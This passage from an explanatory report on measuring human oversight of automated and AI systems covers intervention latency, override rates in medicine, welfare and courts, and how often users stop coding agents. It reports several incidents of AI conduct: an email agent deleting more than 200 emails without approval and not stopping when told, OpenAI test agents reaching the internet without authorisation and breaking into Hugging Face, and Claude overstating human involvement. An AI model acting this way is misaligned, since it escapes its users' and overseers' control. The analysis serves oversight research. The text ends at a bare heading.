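The median of the six recorded times is 25 seconds. The other four clerks had not intervened when observation ended at 120 seconds, so their times are longer than that, if they would ever have intervened. Statisticians call such observations censored. Including them raises the median to 45 seconds, halfway between the fifth and sixth times. If only four clerks had blocked the payment, the bank would know only that the median was more than 120 seconds.

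The Kaplan–Meier method is the usual tool when the tests run for different lengths of time. Suppose ten other clerks take the test. One blocks the payment after 10 seconds and another after 20, so 80% have not yet blocked it. A third clerk's computer crashes at 25 seconds, which leaves seven under observation. When one of those seven blocks the payment at 30 seconds, the share who have not yet blocked it falls to 80% × 6/7, or about 69%. The third clerk counts in the calculation only until her computer crashes.

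The method assumes that people who drop out were as likely to intervene later as those who remain. This is plausible when a computer crashes, but not when a clerk approves the payment, because she can no longer block it. The bank should keep her in the total as someone who never blocked the payment, since treating her as unobserved would assume that she might still have done so.

### Latency and the intervention window

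Liu and Xu cite a definition of meaningful human control as the ability to make informed choices in adequate time. How much time is adequate depends on the intervention window, which designers can sometimes choose.

The bank's 60-second rule is a time-limited veto, meaning the system acts unless somebody objects in time. The idea goes back to a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT, who proposed a scale of levels of automation between full human control and full machine control. At one level, the computer chooses an action and tells the person in time to stop it. Later versions describe this level as a restricted time to veto. According to a book chapter published by O'Reilly, critics complained that the scale didn't tell designers how to use it, though Sheridan and Verplank had never meant it to. The scale also doesn't specify how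 many seconds a veto needs.

A veto helps with measurement because the bank knows exactly when the window closes. But silence counts as approval, so the log entry is the same whether the clerk checked the payment and agreed with the tool or was away from the desk.

Now combine the window with the first branch's latencies, which have a median of 30 seconds and a log standard deviation of 1. The window is twice the median, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so the window ends 0.69 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve. About 76% of interventions fall below that point and arrive in time. If the clerks' catch rate is 30%, then

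*errors stopped in time = 0.30 × 0.76 ≈ 0.23*

Although 76% of the interventions are fast enough, only about 23% of the wrong recommendations are stopped, because clerks don't intervene on most of them. The 23% also assumes that clerks are equally fast with every kind of error. If subtle frauds take longer to recognise, the bank may stop the crude ones in time and still lose more money than the 23% suggests.

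If the payment system takes 15 seconds to stop a transfer, the clerks have only 45 seconds to intervene. About 66% of their interventions then arrive in time, and the share of errors stopped falls to about 20%.

The bank could tell its clerks to hurry. If their median latency fell to 15 seconds with the same relative spread, and they still caught 30% of errors, 92% of interventions would be in time and the share of errors stopped would rise to 28%. Even instant reactions couldn't raise that share above 30%. But if hurrying pushed the catch rate below about 25%, the bank would stop fewer errors than before.

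Doubling the window to two minutes would also make 92% of interventions timely without requiring anyone to act faster, but it would delay every legitimate payment. In some systems, an undo function can lengthen the window without delaying the action.

### Too short and too long

A very short latency may mean that nobody reviewed the recommendation, as with the insurance reviewers who spent seconds on each claim, while if latency is very long, the recommendation may have taken effect before anyone intervened. An organisation that tries to improve a single average can fix one of these problems while making the other worse.

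No single number of seconds separates good latency from bad for every task. Two minutes might be quick for a disputed payment but would be too slow to be useful on a motorway. An organisation can work out limits for a particular task, though. The lower limit is the time a competent person needs to check an unfamiliar case, which the organisation can estimate by watching experienced reviewers do the work properly. The upper limit is the intervention window minus the time the system takes to stop. The organisation can then count the responses that fall outside these limits and examine some of them to see why. A response below the lower limit may have an innocent explanation, such as the clerk already knowing the customer.

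Sometimes a proper check takes longer than the time available. If it takes 90 seconds and the money leaves after 60, the clerks can't finish in time, and training won't close the 30-second gap. The bank has to change the window or the task, and until it does, it shouldn't present the clerks as a safeguard.

### Take-over times in automated driving

Automated driving probably offers the best measurements of intervention latency, because researchers have run the same kind of test many times. In each test, a car drives itself until something happens that it can't handle, and the driver has to brake, steer or press a button. The intervention window, known in this research as the "time budget", ends when the car would hit something or reach a limit of the automation.

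Zhang and colleagues combined 129 such studies, with 4,556 participants and 520 average take-over times from different experimental conditions. The overall average was 2.72 seconds. The condition averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

In studies that compared two conditions directly, drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer to take over than those who weren't. A visual task that left their hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover, so results from practised participants call for caution. Alerts with sound or vibration produced responses 1.41 seconds faster than purely visual ones, though each comparison rests on five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found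 no consistent effect of age.

Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had a larger time budget. In an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, drivers with budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds took over after an average of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds respectively. People seem to use some of the extra time they get, and another review found that longer budgets went with better take-overs as well as slower ones. So latency partly reflects how much time people think they have. If the bank shortened its window to 30 seconds and its clerks responded faster, it would have no reason to conclude that they were in better control.

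The averages also obscure the slowest drivers, who matter most. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of slides on the same research, that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. We can roughly estimate the share of slow take-overs from the studies that reported both a mean and a median, in which the mean was about 1.12 times the median. If the times are log-normal, that ratio implies a log standard deviation of about 0.48. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, about one take-over in 70 would then last more than 7 seconds, too many for a manufacturer with a million cars on the road to ignore.

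A quick take-over also does not show that the driver understood the situation. TinyFish, a software vendor, describes a simulator study with 79 participants. Drivers who had been focused on a text or a video gripped the wheel again just as quickly as those who had been watching the traffic, but then strayed 8 to 9 centimetres farther from the centre of the lane. This account is secondhand, but it fits Martens and Zhang's warning that take-over time is not the same as take-over quality.

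These takeover times are too short to use as a standard for AI recommendations. In most of the experiments, an alarm told drivers to take over, so they didn't have to work out whether the car was making a mistake. A clerk reviewing a payment that the tool has cleared gets no alarm, and her job is mostly to find the mistake.

### Two agents that people stopped too late

When an AI agent acts without first recommending anything, latency has to be measured from the first unwanted action. The damage can grow until the agent stops. If an agent deletes one email a second, it will delete 20 emails during a 20-second delay.

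In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was using an autonomous agent called OpenClaw to manage her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox. Yue wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), that she "couldn't stop it from my phone" and had to run to her computer.

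Yue seems to have noticed, understood and decided quickly. She was delayed in acting because the agent carried on after she told it to stop, and the control that worked was somewhere else. Yan takes the case to show that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit, and that a person may intervene too late once an agent is running by itself.

The agent had behaved well for weeks on a less important test inbox. This gave some evidence of how often it would go wrong, but it didn't show how fast she could stop it, because the trial included no interventions to time. A better trial would have included a deliberate attempt to use the phone to stop the agent.

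In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally gained unauthorised access to the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives times that split the latency into the delay before the alert and the delay after it. The agents reached the outside internet on 8 July at 00:06 UTC. A monitoring tool raised the alert that started OpenAI's response on 19 July at 12:03, and staff began stopping the active test runs at 17:37 that day.

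The latency was about 11.7 days from onset to the start of the shutdown, but only 5 hours and 34 minutes from the alert. An organisation that started its clock at the alert would report a latency of under six hours and leave out the delay before it, which made up about 98% of the total and most needed fixing. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July, so even if staff had stopped the runs within a second of the alert, they would have been about eight days too late to prevent it.

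## What do override records show in medicine, public services and the courts?

Hospitals have the longest records of how people respond to software's advice. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a paper on using clinicians' overrides to train AI, traces the research back two decades to work on medication safety. When a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's software checks it against the patient's record and may show an alert, for example if the patient is allergic to the drug. The doctor can cancel the prescription, change it, or override the alert and prescribe the drug anyway.

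### Medication alerts

Most of this software is rule-based, so an alert appears whenever a prescription meets a preset condition. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts. Prescribers overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of them, depending on the study. Pharmacists, doctors or nurses then checked the overrides against patients' records and clinical guidelines, and judged 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate.

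Part of that spread comes from how researchers judged the overrides. Reviewers within a research team usually agreed with each other, but each team wrote its own criteria, with no common standard. In one intensive care study in the review, none of the overrides of drug-interaction alerts counted as appropriate, while in another 84% did. Only five of the 23 studies examined patient harm. Poly and colleagues report that all five found more adverse drug effects where overrides were inappropriate.

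*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined one type of alert at 36 primary care practices linked to two teaching hospitals in Boston. The software used a patient's age, weight and a blood test to estimate how well their kidneys worked. If the estimate was low and the doctor prescribed a drug that damages the kidneys or is cleared by them, the software changed the default dose or suggested a substitute.

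Over three years, prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 kidney alerts. Researchers randomly sampled 300 overrides from prescribers who had each received more than 20 alerts, and could analyse 289. They judged 85 of these (29.4%) appropriate, mostly because the patient's kidney function had dipped temporarily or was close to the threshold. Prescribers' most common reason was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, but the researchers judged only about a third of those overrides appropriate. They judged 2 of 43 overrides for new prescriptions appropriate, a much lower share than for renewals.

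These figures show that the catch rate can be high without much discernment if prescribers override nearly every alert. The 40 prescribers with more than 20 alerts each overrode 90.5% of them. If 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate, then out of every 100 alerts about 27 were wrong and overridden, 64 were right and overridden, and 9 or 10 were accepted. Nobody reviewed the accepted alerts, but the catch rate was about 74% even if all of them were wrong, and the false override rate was about 87% even if all of them were right.

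A prescriber's override rate was also a poor indicator of how often their overrides were appropriate. The 25 most frequent overriders rejected 95.0% of their alerts and the other prescribers in this group rejected 78.9%, but the shares of appropriate overrides were similar, at 28.4% and 31.6%. The one clear exception was the diabetes drug metformin, for which 21% of the frequent overriders' overrides were appropriate, compared with 54% for doctors who overrode less often.

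### When overriding most alerts is right

Whether a high override rate like the Boston prescribers' is bad depends on how many alerts deserve attention. If 90 of 100 alerts are irrelevant, a perfect prescriber would have a 90% override rate. A prescriber who overrode only half would follow at least 40 irrelevant alerts, and some of her patients would lose a drug they needed.

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied alerts from rule-based software at two hospitals in Riyadh. Between June 2015 and December 2017, the software produced 4.4 million alerts, and doctors overrode 95.2% of them. Inpatient orders averaged more than three alerts per medication. Four fifths of all alerts warned of a duplicate drug, and many of these had trivial causes. For instance, a doctor who wants to give 9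 mg of warfarin has to combine tablets of different strengths, and this could trigger several duplicate alerts.

Two pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides and judged 79% appropriate. The sample contained similar numbers of most alert types, although duplicates were far more common in practice. Weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it raises the figure to roughly 87%. At that rate, about half a million of the 4.2 million overrides would still be inappropriate, though the estimate for each type is based on at most about 40 cases.

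Bad overrides were concentrated among drug-allergy alerts, where they could do the most damage. Doctors overrode duplicate alerts and drug-allergy alerts at similar rates (94.7% and 91.3%), but the pharmacists approved of 86% of the sampled overrides for duplicates and only 62% of those for allergies. This pattern fits alert fatigue, in which people who see many useless alerts stop examining the useful ones. *Learning from Disagreement* cites earlier work that attributes alert fatigue to workload and repeated exposure. A hospital that wants fewer bad overrides should probably start by switching off useless alerts, because telling doctors to override less would also make them obey more of those alerts.

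The Riyadh software prompted doctors for a reason after each override, which might have helped separate good overrides from bad ones. In 38% of cases, doctors chose "no overridden reason selected" from the menu. When they typed something instead, about two thirds of the entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

### Machine-learning recommendations

A machine-learning system bases its alerts on patterns in past cases, so in principle it can raise fewer and better-justified alerts. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested one such system, MedGuard, in the outpatient clinics of a Taiwanese hospital during 2023. MedGuard had learned which drugs go with which diagnoses from 1.3 billion past prescriptions. It raised an alert when nothing in the patient's record explained a drug, and suggested diagnoses that would explain it.

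MedGuard made about one suggestion per 100 medications, while the outpatient clinics in Riyadh had about 39 alerts per 100. Doctors rejected 43% of MedGuard's alerts, a far lower override rate than in most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. However, a doctor could often resolve a MedGuard alert by adding a missing diagnosis without changing the drug. That is much easier to accept than advice to change the treatment, so the comparison overstates the newer system's advantage. Some of the study's authors are affiliated with AESOP Technology, which developed MedGuard.

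Acceptance of MedGuard's alerts fell from 72% to 51% during the year. Doctors may have grown tired of the alerts, but the number of doctors using the system also rose from 17 to 44, and those who joined later may have had less use for it. Acceptance ranged from 11% among cancer and blood specialists to 97% among eye doctors, so the hospital's average describes few of its doctors. The study did not determine how many of the rejections were right.

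Few other studies of clinical AI report overrides. A 2026 review of 50 studies, *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, found override rates in only four, ranging from 12% to 38%. Those rates are low compared with those for medication alerts, but four studies are too few to establish what is normal. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease*, another 2026 review, covers trials of rule-based and AI-based tools. In the five trials with acceptance figures, clinicians followed between 17% and 74% of the advice.

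Missing responses can change such figures greatly. *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, published in 2025, reports a randomised trial in which an AI flagged patients whose cancer seemed to be getting worse, and their doctors received an email and a short survey. Doctors disagreed with the AI in 44 of 254 survey responses (17.3%), but these were only 2.1% of the 2,136 notifications sent. Nobody knows what the doctors who didn't answer thought. When the researchers reviewed the 44 disagreements, they found only one clear false positive. In 27 others, the scans showed a mixed response to treatment, or progression that was slow or uncertain, and a reasonable doctor could have agreed or disagreed with the AI.

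*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), a test on stored images, provides the most detailed evidence on whether clinicians override AI advice when they should. Clinicians diagnosed each image, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments and rejected its advice in 104 of those. Where they disagreed, their final diagnosis was correct in 96% of the cases where they accepted the advice and 32% of the cases where they rejected it. Professors rejected the advice more often than trainees, but were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they did so. With this AI, more overrides would probably have led to more mistakes. In a clinic, though, the clinicians might have known things about the patient that the AI did not.

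### Systems that people almost never overruled

In 2014, Poland's job centres began to use software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. The software used 24 pieces of information about each person, some of them from a computer-based interview, according to Jędrzej Niklas's article *Poland* for AlgorithmWatch. The software put about 30% of people in the third group, for those with the most serious difficulties, and in practice job centres offered them little. They also had no right of appeal, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology* by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska.

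The government initially meant the software to advise clerks, who could change its result. Early statistics suggest they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. If the software put at least 10 in 100 people in the wrong group, clerks corrected at most a tenth of its mistakes.

In the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that the profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said it should change, so this override rate is weak evidence that clerks trusted the software. Niklas reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. *How Context Matters*, a study of how the Polish caseworkers oversaw the software, argues that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology shape oversight, in addition to the cognitive biases that most research had focused on.

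The log may also have missed some of the clerks' influence. Clerks had to match each spoken answer to an option on a list, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work, so one who knew the scoring could in principle change the person's group without pressing the override button. Niklas writes that practice varied between offices, and that some adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person's expectations. The computer could therefore have determined every decision in some offices and had little influence in others, even with a national override rate of 1%.

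The state audit office later found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory against women, among others. In 2018, Poland's constitutional court ruled against it on the narrower ground that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data it could use. The government then moved to abolish it by December 2019.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. It compared the tests and treatments on insurance claims with a list of the conditions that Cigna accepted for them. If a claim didn't match the list, the system marked it for denial and a company doctor signed off. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours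 at the average pace.

Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patients' records. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It also said the system sped up payment for routine screenings, and that no patient lost care because the review took place after treatment. That last point is fair, but patients still had to pay the bills.

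If the documents are accurate, 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file, so the doctors could not have assessed whether an individual patient needed the test. The reporting gives no override rate because it was unclear how many claims went through the system and were approved. Many of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's policies, but the speed of review doesn't show whether they were.

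Appeals offer a second chance to override a denial, but few patients use them. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial. At that rate, about 95% of wrong denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded, unless people with wrong denials appealed more often than others. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna denied his claim for a $350 vitamin D deficiency blood test as medically unnecessary. Cigna upheld the denial, although the test had confirmed the deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

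### Faulty scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave researchers a rare chance to see how experienced staff respond when a real system is wrong. Call workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the score for the risk that the child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

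For part of this time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so some of the displayed scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers saw and the decisions they made. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Workers overrode the mandatory mark in 34% of all cases where it appeared, and in 43% of those where it appeared only because of the fault. The 43% is a catch rate for this kind of error, and the false override rate must be below 34%. So workers were somewhat more likely to override the mark when it was wrong, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

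Workers did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The investigations mostly supported these decisions, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores and for only 15% of the others in that range. Scores that were too high made less difference to workers' decisions, except at the top of the scale.

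The workers most likely weighed the score alongside their own reading of the case. They did not ignore the tool altogether: the county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but the rate for reports whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation rose from 58% to 71%. The workers may still never have noticed an error in the scores. Someone who ignored the screen and judged each call by what she heard would also seem to correct faulty scores, because the facts that raise the true score would worry her too.

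The study shows less about errors in the model itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues count a score as wrong if it differs from what the tool should have calculated, but a correctly calculated score can still be badly mistaken about a child. The fault was also unusually easy to compensate for, because workers could look up the true records in another database and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The county opens cases only after investigating, so nobody knows how many of the families it didn't investigate needed help.

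### Judges and outcomes that nobody sees

De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a study of similar errors in Maryland courts, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences. The overall share of errors that judges caught would not show this difference.

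A 2011 Kentucky law made a risk assessment a mandatory part of deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson (2018) used data on more than a million criminal cases to study its effects. Judges set bail quite differently at first, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and over time the judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased. A before-and-after comparison like this can't show whether a judge was right to overrule the assessment in a particular case.

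In a 2019 working paper on Kentucky, which De-Arteaga and colleagues describe, Alex Albright found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more often. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention, but a statewide override rate would not show either one.

It is hard to tell whether bail overrides help because, as with refused loans, nobody finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. An auditor who scores only the visible outcomes therefore leaves out every override in which the judge was stricter than the tool.

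Random assignment of cases to judges offers a partial solution, because each judge then sees a similar mix of defendants. Some courts assign cases more or less this way. Suppose a very lenient judge releases all of her 100 defendants, and 20 of them miss court or commit a crime. A stricter judge releases 70 of his 100, and 10 of them miss court or commit a crime. If he had released all 100, about 20 would have done so, which means about 10 of the 30 he detained would have. The people he detained were therefore riskier than average, but about two thirds of them would have attended court and committed no crime. Researchers can then ask whether the algorithm would have chosen better if it had detained the same number.

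Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) developed methods of this general kind in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. In the court system they studied, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to use more of the relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

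This is strong evidence both against treating overrides as valuable in themselves and against removing judges' discretion altogether, which would lose the contribution of the best tenth of judges. But it comes from one court system, and the method has weaknesses. Few judges release everybody, so researchers have to extrapolate from the most lenient ones. The outcome measure also ignores things a judge may care about, such as whether a defendant will lose his job in detention.

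### Why the same rate means different things

Doctors in Taiwan rejected 43% of MedGuard's alerts, and call workers in Pennsylvania overrode 43% of the marks that appeared by mistake. The Pennsylvania county should want its rate as high as possible, because the rate covers only wrong recommendations. It is hard to say whether the Taiwanese hospital should want a higher or lower rate, because its figure includes right and wrong rejections in unknown proportions.

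The effort needed to override also differs. A doctor can usually dismiss a medication alert with a click or two and carry on with what she had already decided to do. In Allegheny County, a worker had to persuade a supervisor, and a Polish clerk risked having to defend the decision later. An override is better evidence of independent judgement when agreeing would have been easier. By that standard, the 34% override rate for mandatory investigations is stronger evidence than the 95% rate for alerts in Riyadh.

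Systems also differ in when they require a person to make a decision. Medication software issues an alert only when it detects a problem, so its override rate leaves out every dangerous prescription it failed to flag. The Polish software classified everyone who registered, so the denominator of its override rate included all its errors, which a clerk could in theory have found.

An organisation can learn more by comparing its override rate with last year's, or with that of colleagues who handle similar cases, than by comparing it with a rate from another field. For example, if doctors in Riyadh had overridden only 5% of duplicate-drug alerts, they would have changed millions of sensible prescriptions. At a Polish job centre, the same rate would have been more than five times the one recorded, and perhaps a sign that clerks had enough time to disagree with the recommendations.

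## How often do people stop an AI agent's harmful actions?

An AI agent that writes software may try to run dozens of commands in an hour. Its user can stop it by refusing a permission prompt, which is a request to approve or deny one action before the agent takes it, or by interrupting the agent while it works. Most of the public data on how often people do either comes from Anthropic, an AI company whose coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer.

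### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses usage logs from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 past sessions chose full auto-approval (no prompts) in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 past sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%. Anthropic defines a turn as the period from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

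Experienced users approve more and also interrupt more. Anthropic interprets the logs as showing that these users check fewer steps in advance and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. For example, if the agent is about to delete the wrong folder, a user who approves each action can click "deny", and the log shows no interruption. A user on auto-approval never sees a prompt, so she has to interrupt the agent to prevent the deletion.

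This probably isn't the whole explanation. Suppose people's habits within each mode never changed, and only the share of auto-approved turns rose, from 20% to 40%. For the overall interruption rate to go from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt about 21% of auto-approved turns and only 1% of the others, which is hard to believe. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Users who reach 750 sessions are also those who kept using the product, so they may have differed from the average newcomer from the start.

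The interruption rate doesn't measure how often people stop harmful actions, because nobody knows how many of the uninterrupted turns contained something the user should have stopped. Many interruptions have little to do with harm. Anthropic had its model, Claude, sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. A falling rate can therefore be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

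A user watching an agent also has little time to interrupt a typical turn, since the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. But by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, and few people would watch a screen for that long.

In logs from agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, people were less involved in harder tasks. Claude classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

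### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops in Anthropic's sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval before an action.

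Stopping to ask the user a question has an advantage over being interrupted because the agent waits for the answer, which keeps the intervention window open while the user thinks. But an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may also ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

An organisation should separately count the times an agent stops on its own. If the agent stops to ask a question and the user answers "no, do it the other way", the user has changed what the agent will do, but a log of denials and interruptions would not record it.

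### Measuring who is doing the work

On some tasks the person and the agent take turns, and then it matters how much the person does after stepping in. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, asked 20 people to complete 20 tasks each with an agent that operates websites. They treat any unbroken run of steps by the person as one intervention, and define these measures:

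- Intervention frequency: the number of interventions divided by all steps, human and agent.
- Intervention intensity: the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps.
- Handback rate: the share of interventions after which the agent takes at least one more step.

Suppose the agent takes four steps towards booking a flight, the user takes two, the agent takes three more and the user completes the purchase. The user intervened twice in ten steps, so the frequency is 20%. The intensity is the user's three steps divided by the agent's seven, or 43%. The agent resumed work after only the first intervention, so the handback rate is 50%. Elsewhere the paper describes intensity as the percentage of actions that are human, which would be 30% here, so anyone comparing figures has to check which formula was used.

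The handback rate, or how often people return control to the agent after stepping in, distinguishes people whom a count of interventions would group together. Some participants stepped in rarely and late, then finished the task themselves. Others stepped in earlier, fixed one thing and returned control. A third group almost never intervened, and the measures can't show whether they were satisfied or had stopped looking. A low handback rate may mean that people are giving up on the agent, even if they intervene no more often than before.

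Participants intervened to fix mistakes, express preferences they hadn't mentioned (such as a brand of toothpaste), and get past obstacles like captchas. Most of these interventions were ordinary collaboration on low-stakes tasks, so the study provides little evidence about dangerous actions.

Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict when a person would step in, so that the agent would ask only at those moments. The best model predicted correctly on 85.3% of steps, the same score as a program that always predicts no intervention, but it was much better at predicting when interventions would happen. Sixteen users of an agent with this feature rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier users had rated the version without it. The method's weakness for safety is that a model trained on past interventions learns nothing from harmful actions that people failed to notice.

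### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company infers that many users click through by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone can't prove that users click by reflex, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if harmful commands were rare.

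Users reject far more of the agent's plans than its commands, turning down 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval before starting work. People are therefore willing to refuse the agent, but they aren't necessarily 13 times as careful with plans as with commands, since someone can reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach. Plans are also easier to judge, because the user mostly needs to know what she wants, whereas to judge a command she has to know what it will do.

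The 97% approval rate also excludes every action that ran without a permission prompt. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### One dangerous command among many

To measure a catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. This seeded command never ran, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, an AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead.

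The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also states how often the two disagreed, so the full breakdown follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, so the ones it missed seem to have been harder for people too.

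People also did worse later in a session, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the late group may have been less careful from the beginning. Placing the dangerous command at random would have ruled out this second explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

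Another reason for caution is that Anthropic sells the product and gains when customers leave it running, although an outside vendor recorded the responses. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a mistake, so they may have read less carefully than a programmer whose own company's database was at risk. It is also unclear how well they understood commands of this kind, since the article calls them "professional testers" but its chart caption calls them "paid developers".

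The average across the 1,053 testers is precise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 16%, but each tester saw only one seeded command, so we can't tell how much individuals differ. Everybody might catch about one dangerous command in seven, or one person in seven might catch nearly all of them and the rest none. In the second case, a company could improve oversight by choosing its reviewers better.

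The most serious omission is how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a block, but it doesn't report how many of those blocks were justified.

Even so, these weaknesses would have to be very large to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, so the classifier probably catches more commands of this kind than people working through a stream of prompts do. But the 13.6% figure is much less reliable as an estimate of the share of such commands that programmers catch in their own work.

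### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had already flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

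This is weaker evidence than the seeded test because the rates are calculated only from flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 20 of them seriously harmful. If monitoring flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The modes would be equally dangerous, but auto mode would look safer because monitoring flagged more of its harmless sessions. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish what share of all sessions in each mode were harmful.

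Users also chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. A model did the grading, which adds uncertainty, especially about whether a user "explicitly" asked for something.

### Automatic review instead of prompts

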